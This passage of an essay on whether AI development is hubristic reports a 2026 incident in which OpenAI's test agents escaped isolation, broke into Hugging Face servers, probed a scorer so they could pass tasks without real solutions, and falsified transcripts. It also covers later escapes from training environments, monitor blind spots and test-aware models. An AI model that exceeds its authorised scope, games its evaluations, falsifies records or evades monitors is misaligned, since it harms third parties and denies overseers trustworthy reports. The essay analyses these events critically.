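| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads to an investigation | Staff stop the test and connect it with the break-in |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI realised only a week after the attack ended that its earlier enquiry had been about a break-in by its own agents. It disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

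OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and then took part anyway.

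Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended errors in the test. OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass without a real solution. The agents already had answers that would have passed, but they kept going because they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them, which OpenAI's version did not do.

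The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the records. They covered only the days up to 13 July and left out OpenAI's response. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, which interfered with the measurements people needed to correct the agents.

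OpenAI's confidence in its isolation may have been reasonable in early May, but not after 27 June, when responders knew that agents were using the shared service to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. The repairs in early July fixed particular flaws, but the agents still had the same impossible tasks when OpenAI restarted the tests about two days later. The company came to see the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a report on the August findings.

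Premise 5 is easy to establish, since Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of the test. Premise 4 is harder, because nobody in the published record seems to have boasted that the agents could not escape. The staff who saw the warning in May were not those who decided to resume testing in July, so the company as a whole was overconfident, although perhaps no individual was. A company can still be at fault for this, because it decides who must hear such warnings and who can stop a test. In OpenAI's favour, it published an embarrassing chronology and let outsiders inspect more than a thousand transcripts while its own inquiry was still open.

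### Forecasts that were too low

OpenAI's error was partly that it underestimated its technology, whereas the charge of hubris usually suggests that developers think too highly of theirs. The company says that it based its controls on its understanding of the threat at the time, and the agents proved more capable than those controls allowed for. One of the outside investigators published an account called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

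Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress in general. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts said about 9 percent and the superforecasters about 2 percent. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their systems had reached that standard. In 2026 the institute said recent test results suggested that its newer panel of experts was still substantially underestimating progress.

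People have also overestimated the dangers. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive text. It released smaller versions first, then published the full model in November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. As with recombinant DNA, the fear was exaggerated, but acting on it did little harm.

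A sceptic could say that errors in both directions show ordinary uncertainty and no special tendency towards hubris. That seems right about forecasts of progress, which are not claims to control anything. The argument is less reassuring about containment, because a developer who underestimates her agents may let them into somebody else's computers. That is worse than paying for security she did not need because she overestimated them.

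### Pauses and repairs

After the incident, OpenAI shut down the family of research models involved and restricted access to their weights. It reported that all their work had stopped by 23 July, then found one more copy in use and shut it down on 29 July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a two-week pause, announced in August, in one stage of training for models the company intended to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It says meeting its new security standards has been very costly and has delayed its research.

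These measures did not prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that this pause ended on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the training environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their virtual computers, reach the internet and communicate with agents they should not have been able to contact. Staff fixed the flaws and cut the training environment off from the internet, which OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls "building an offline world".

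This was a much better test than the one in early July, when OpenAI repaired the damage and assumed the repairs would hold. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Routes that take more effort may still exist, and a more capable model may find some that these agents missed.

Outsiders have been able to check only part of the work. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its public products, but they had not verified this. By then OpenAI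 had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which it had discovered by reviewing old records.

Some critics want companies to stop developing such systems altogether, but a company can also decline to release a particular one. In late September OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done. This decision is the clearest sign of change, because in April 2025 the company had released an update despite its testers' doubts.

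OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI was raising money at the time and that its rival Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public days later. This timing gives customers reason to ask how often each version exceeded its instructions in the same tests, and whether anyone outside the company ran those tests, although it does not show that OpenAI hurried.

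### What a developer can take back

OpenAI could withdraw its update to GPT-4o because ChatGPT is a hosted model. The weights stay on the company's computers and users send their requests there, so staff can replace one version with another for everyone at once. Withdrawal still gets harder as people come to depend on a model, which Collingridge would have expected. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

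Nobody can withdraw a model in this way once its weights are public. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to copy. A developer who discovers a fault in published weights can release a corrected version, but cannot make anyone use it or stop people from copying the faulty one.

Retraining is easy enough that a developer can repair a misaligned model with a few hundred examples, but this also lets anyone who has the weights undo the developer's precautions. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from one of OpenAI's models by training it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. They used a service that OpenAI hosted and could therefore restrict or close, but someone with a downloaded model does not need such a service.

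Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders study it closely and repeat one another's experiments. Betley's team, for example, confirmed emergent misalignment in a model whose weights Alibaba had published. Publication therefore improves prediction but makes correction harder. A developer can lessen the problem by hosting the model for a long period of public use before publishing its weights, but it will learn little in that time about what people would do with the safeguards removed.

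Developers cannot undo some of a model's effects even while they still control the model. Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords and keys but could not make its private data secret again. Restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o ended the flattery in new conversations but did not reverse decisions people had already made on the model's advice. Text and code written by models also spread to websites and other companies' products, where the developer cannot find them all or correct them.

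OpenAI expects that other developers' models, including some with public weights, will soon match the one that drove the attack on Hugging Face. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI took four days to report that this model and related models had been shut down, and ten days to shut down the last copy it found, even though it had not released any of them.

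## Whether the objection extends to superhuman AI

OpenAI eventually found and shut down the models that had broken into Hugging Face. A superhuman AI, also called a superintelligence, would outperform people at almost all intellectual work, so people might not be able to find it and shut it down. Nobody has built one, but people were asking long before ChatGPT whether it would be hubristic to try. Some of them saw engineered organisms and thinking machines as parts of the same problem.

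### One argument for several technologies

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (mainly machines that assemble things atom by atom). He noted that mosquitoes had become resistant to DDT and bacteria to antibiotics. He thought such surprises happen because any change to a complex system "will cascade in ways that are difficult to predict". As an engineer, he had also spent decades trying to make software reliable, and this experience suggested to him that "we tend to overestimate our design abilities", which is close to premise 3 of the hubris objection.

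Joy doubted that people could correct their mistakes, because all three technologies might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He therefore wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research, as the United States had given up biological weapons before the treaty of 1972. That precedent is less encouraging than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Joy did expect verification to be difficult, especially for technologies that companies sell.

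Bill Joy's forecasts were mixed at best. He thought atom-by-atom assemblers were quite likely within 20 years, and nobody has built them. His friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. That may be true, but getting used to the changes would not mean that people controlled them.

In *Complexity and Governance*, the ethicist Wendell Wallach says that geoengineers who try to cool the planet intervene in a complex system that already exists, while the builders of AI networks create new systems and entangle them with critical infrastructure. He lists five causes of disaster in complex systems: incompetence or wrongdoing, flawed design, underestimated risks, unforeseen events, and "normal accidents", in which nobody does anything wrong.

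In a talk about his book *A Dangerous Master* (2015), Wallach gave the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as an example of a normal accident. Three components failed at once, and engineers had considered backups for each but not that combination of failures. They could hardly have checked every combination, since a plant with 1,000 components has about 166 million sets of three.

Wallach is less drastic than Joy. He rejects Collingridge's dilemma as too simple, because he thinks every technology passes through "inflection points" at which a small change of course makes a large difference later. When he first made this argument, he was deeply sceptical that anyone knew enough to build a machine with human intelligence. In a preface to the reissued *A Dangerous Master* (2024), he wrote that there was no clear evidence that releasing a genetically modified organism had caused a major crisis,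 and that clean energy had become cheap much faster than he predicted. His mistake about clean energy suggests that people may not recognise an inflection point until they have passed it.

### Which premises carry over

| Premise | Language models so far | A superhuman system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system is complex | Holds: models interact with users, software and one another | Holds |
| 2. Developers believe they can predict or correct the effects | Holds for many releases | Unclear, since some developers admit they may fail |
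| 3. That belief exceeds the evidence | Holds in some recorded cases | Holds for prediction, but disputed for correction |
| 4. The excess is culpable | Depends on the case | Harder to excuse, because the warnings are public |
| 5. Other people bear the risk | Holds | Holds for nearly everyone |

Premise 2 is less simple than it looks, because some heads of AI companies have said that the technology could cause human extinction, so they are not claiming to have it under control. A common justification for continuing is that somebody less careful would otherwise build it first. But a company that argues this must believe it is more careful than its rivals. That belief may be overplacement, since several companies can hold it and at most one can be right.

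Most of the argument is about premise 3, and especially about whether developers could correct a superhuman system's mistakes.

### Attempts to prove that control must fail

Some authors think they can settle the matter by proof. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once in the middle of the highway. Under delegated control, the car drives him to a gym without waiting for orders, because exercise would do him good. Between these extremes, one car pulls over at the first safe place and another guesses that he needs a toilet. Literal obedience can be dangerous, but the more the car decides for itself, the less the passenger controls it. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can have both complete safety and complete control.

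His proof against explicit control uses the order "Disobey!" A machine disobeys whether or not it carries out this order, because carrying it out means disobeying. The logic is sound, but the result is harmless, since a car that ignored the order and kept driving safely would endanger nobody.

Yampolskiy also cites the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby, who showed that a regulator that works by measuring errors can never be perfect, because if it removed every error it would have nothing left to measure. A household thermostat has the same limit but still keeps a house comfortable. The weakest step in Yampolskiy's argument is his demand for 100 percent certainty. He says that partial safety does not exist where extinction is possible, yet he also grants that people could give up some capability to get a useful system with "only a limited degree of risk".

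The size of that risk matters. If a system has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance over a century is 63 percent. At 0.01 percent a year, it is 1 percent. Yampolskiy has compared permanent control to a perpetual motion machine, and he is right that any constant yearly risk makes disaster almost certain in the end. But if the risk started at 1 percent and people halved it every year, the total risk over all time would stay below 2 percent, though we cannot prove whether people would manage that.

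The philosopher Marcus Arvan makes a similar argument about testing in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025). Researchers can observe a model in only a tiny share of the situations it might meet. In his example, a model could have learned either to tell people the truth, or to tell them the truth until a certain date, when it gains power over humanity, and lie from then on. Every test before that date fits both possibilities equally well. Arvan concludes that no test can reliably show that a model is aligned.

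As it stands, this argument would rule out far too much. Every lorry that has crossed a bridge safely is consistent with the rule that the bridge holds only until next Tuesday, but engineers ignore that rule because nothing about steel would make it true. Arvan therefore needs a reason to think that models might learn such rules. He has one, because Jan Betley's team trained a model that gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained a trigger, and Arvan says that models can recognise when researchers are testing them. His narrower claim, that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about situations a model can tell apart from tests, is much harder to answer.

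Arvan's remedy is to treat AI as societies treat people, with police, armies and incentives to behave. This seems to be the weakest step in his argument. Police officers also judge people from limited evidence, and they can deter a criminal because no criminal is much stronger or cleverer than all of them together.

### Engineering without a theory

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI, with consequences severe enough to threaten humanity's survival. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die* notes that they limit the claim to systems built with anything like current techniques.

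The book compares AI with launching space probes, running nuclear reactors and securing computers. Engineers in those fields understand how their machines work and still suffer disasters. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one team's software used pounds where another's expected metric units. AI developers face similar difficulties without a comparable theory of how their systems work. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 11* list the chapter on their methods as "An Alchemy, Not a Science". Soares's essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* describes modern AI engineering as building enormous networks and training them on enormous amounts of data, without trying to understand minds.

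In *AGI ruin: a list of lethalities*, Yudkowsky expects attempts to align superhuman AI to fail because people will have to succeed on what he calls the "first critical try". He does not claim that the problem would defeat human scientists if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts.

Joy describes a case in which people did succeed on the first try. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, and the physicist Edward Teller later dismissed the possibility altogether. The physicists could calculate the risk because they understood the nuclear reactions involved. AI developers have no equation that would give them a similar figure. Even so, a hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954 released about two and a half times the energy its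 designers had predicted, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients. Fallout sickened people on nearby islands.

Critics have pointed out that the comparison with engineering is selective. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that training a model is unlike computer security or rocket science. Security experts defend against an enemy who searches for weaknesses, but a model in training is not such an enemy, he says, and raising a child may be a better comparison. Pope has a point about analogies, though his looked stronger before OpenAI's agents evaded their isolation during training in May 2026. Parents also know roughly what a child will become, because they have seen other people grow up.

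The argument is weakest in what it infers from comparing AI to alchemy. If AI resembles alchemy, its practitioners should not trust their own forecasts, but it is not obvious why anyone else's would be better. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that loss of control is easy to predict even when the details are not, just as someone who cannot predict a lottery draw can still predict that a particular ticket will lose. For this reply to work, they have to show that safe outcomes are as rare as winning tickets, which does not follow from the field's immaturity. That immaturity does support the more modest claim that a developer who expects to succeed on the first attempt is overconfident.

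The modest claim is enough to support the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published in October 2025. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because critics would not have to show that the system is dangerous.

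The case for prohibition is weakest in its demand for consensus before the prohibition is lifted. If researchers can learn how to control very capable systems only by experimenting with them, the prohibition might block the evidence needed to lift it. Solar geoengineering raises the same difficulty, since researchers cannot learn from small releases what large ones would do. Supporters can answer that researchers would still be free to study weaker models. But somebody would have to decide which models count as weaker, and developers have often been surprised by what a new model can do.

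In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) accept that scientists disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's existence, but argue that the precautionary principle and the right to life already oblige governments to reduce the danger, which could be done without a ban. They note that even the six-month pause requested in a March 2023 open letter did not happen. The biologists who did stop their own experiments in 1974 were a small group who knew one another and had no products on sale.

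### Learning from small failures

Many developers answer that nobody needs to predict a superhuman system from scratch. In its 2023 essay "Planning for AGI and Beyond", OpenAI defended releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems, so that the company and the public could learn from each before the next arrived. This policy, called iterative deployment, relies on corrective control. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, expects people to develop countermeasures along the way. For example, he thinks everyone will have a personal AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages from other AI systems, as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

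*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compared such views by using language models to extract the premises behind opinions that guests expressed on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about whether AI threatens human existence. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but disagree about how quickly capabilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Across the whole debate, the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about causes, and seldom in their values. The sample is only one podcast's guests, and the language models had to supply many premises that speakers left unstated, although two people checked the results for 30 speakers. The finding still matters for the hubris objection because it suggests that evidence could in principle settle much of the dispute.

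In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden leap. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, making products with it, and the slow process by which organisations learn to use those products. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. If AI spreads at a similar pace, societies will have time to adapt. Since nobody can foresee every misuse, they put resilience first, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. For instance, they would rather strengthen computer security everywhere than rely on keeping dangerous models from people who would misuse them.

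This is good advice whatever one thinks of superintelligence. Hugging Face would have benefited from better defences no matter who attacked it. But slow adoption gives less protection against a system that acts before anyone adopts it. OpenAI never meant to release the main model in that attack.

A clean record is also evidence only about similar systems. Even 1,000 releases without a catastrophe would be little evidence that the next model is safe if it could do something none of the others could, such as copying itself to computers its developers do not control. Yampolskiy says that people may have many attempts at the easier control problems but only one at the hardest.

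### A system that reacts to its tests

In some ways, AI is much easier to study than a climate or an ecosystem. A developer can make a thousand copies of a model, change an instruction in half of them and compare the results that afternoon. An operator cooling the planet couldn't run that kind of experiment. Developers can also keep an earlier version of a model and restore it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, whereas nobody could restore Queensland to how it was before cane toads were introduced.

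These advantages depend on the model behaving the same way whether or not someone is testing it. If a model misbehaves in 1 percent of ordinary conversations and behaves no differently in tests, 1,000 tests will almost certainly expose the fault. But if it recognises 99 percent of tests and behaves well in those, it will misbehave in only one test in 10,000, and there is a 90 percent chance that 1,000 tests will reveal nothing. To be as sure of finding the fault as before, the developer would need 100,000 tests, or tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use. Climate scientists do not face this problem, because the climate may surprise them but does not behave differently when they measure it.

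Correction can fail for the same reason. A thermostat works because the heater cannot tamper with the thermometer. A capable AI system might falsify the records its overseers rely on, persuade them that nothing is wrong, or copy itself elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some transcripts, though people still discovered it. The agents were trying to pass a test and the transcripts could have counted against them, so they had a reason to falsify them even if they did not resent being corrected.

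People may also lose the ability to switch a system off even if it doesn't resist. Joy quotes, with evident discomfort, Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski suggested that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". This is an extreme form of Collingridge's entrenchment, and it resembles termination shock because the danger comes from stopping.

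Whether the objection extends to superhuman AI depends on whether minor failures come before serious ones. If a system's first attempts to evade control are clumsy and cause limited damage, developers can learn from them, and iterative deployment is a reasonable answer to the objection. The incidents of 2026 give this view some support. But a developer would overestimate her abilities by assuming that the first serious attempt must also be detectable and reversible. She currently can't test that assumption without building the system.

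### The costs of delay and the confidence of pessimists

Waiting can also do harm. Wallach gives the example of the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, a product of emerging technology. He thinks countless people would have died while waiting for vaccines made by older methods. Superhuman AI might bring many such benefits. Suppose it would save a million lives a year. A ten-year delay would then lead to ten million deaths, or one in 800 of the world's eight billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point.

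That small threshold seems to favour delay, but the calculation assumes delay makes people safer. If careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the risk may rise.

In *Playing God*, the American philosopher Richard Volkman replies to Joy that imposing a moratorium takes as much confidence as doing the research it forbids. He agrees that nobody can foresee the full effects of these technologies, and thinks it is "hubris again" to suppose that anyone knows whether the benefits are worth the risks. He would let many people develop them freely, so that no single error could harm everyone. That works well if each error stays local, but each additional developer adds to the danger if one error can harm everyone. With a 1 percent chance of disaster per developer, 20 independent developers have an 18 percent chance of causing at least one.

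Predictions of doom can also be overconfident. According to the New York Times profile *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, Yudkowsky told the reporter at their first meeting that AI was 99.5 percent likely to kill the reporter. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. Shariatmadari adds that a serial pessimist can still be right, and that readers have every incentive to disbelieve him. Kraus (2025) makes the complaint about certainty in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

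Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the pessimists have no standard argument that anyone could answer. They have a stake in this, since their company develops AI and they are replying to people who say its work will destroy the world. Their charge that the pessimists' claims are unfalsifiable still has some force. If a dangerous system would behave well until it was strong enough to win, its good behaviour today is not evidence for or against the danger. Pessimists need predictions that could fail, such as how often models will try to deceive their overseers as they become more capable.

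None of this excuses an overconfident developer, because the hubris objection does not require a chance of extinction as high as Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent. If the evidence supports a 5 percent chance and a developer acts as though it were zero, she is still at fault for overestimating her control and putting everyone else at risk.

### Developers who ask for a slower pace

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, used to speak as though nobody could slow AI. In an essay on understanding the inner workings of AI models, he wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." In September 2026 he published another essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators whatever others did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,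 agreed on the need to control the pace and promised to match that commitment.

These statements weaken premise 2, because a developer who asks for outside checks is not claiming to have everything under control. But a developer who builds a system she doubts she can control may be reckless instead of hubristic, and the people at risk would have little reason to prefer recklessness.

Critics who share LeCun's view of the risks will regard the companies' alarm as needless. Others suspect self-interest. Well before Amodei's essay, Wallach had warned that leading AI companies might welcome rules too expensive for smaller competitors to follow. A large company can easily afford a few resident evaluators, and their presence may reassure customers and investors.

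Anyone can examine the terms on which the evaluators work, whereas motives are hard to establish from outside. Evaluators need access to the company's most capable models before release, including any it uses only internally, and the freedom to publish findings that embarrass it. When OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the Hugging Face incident, it kept the right to remove confidential information from their report. Before a training run begins, the company should also name someone with the authority to stop it if an evaluator discovers that the model is hiding its behaviour.
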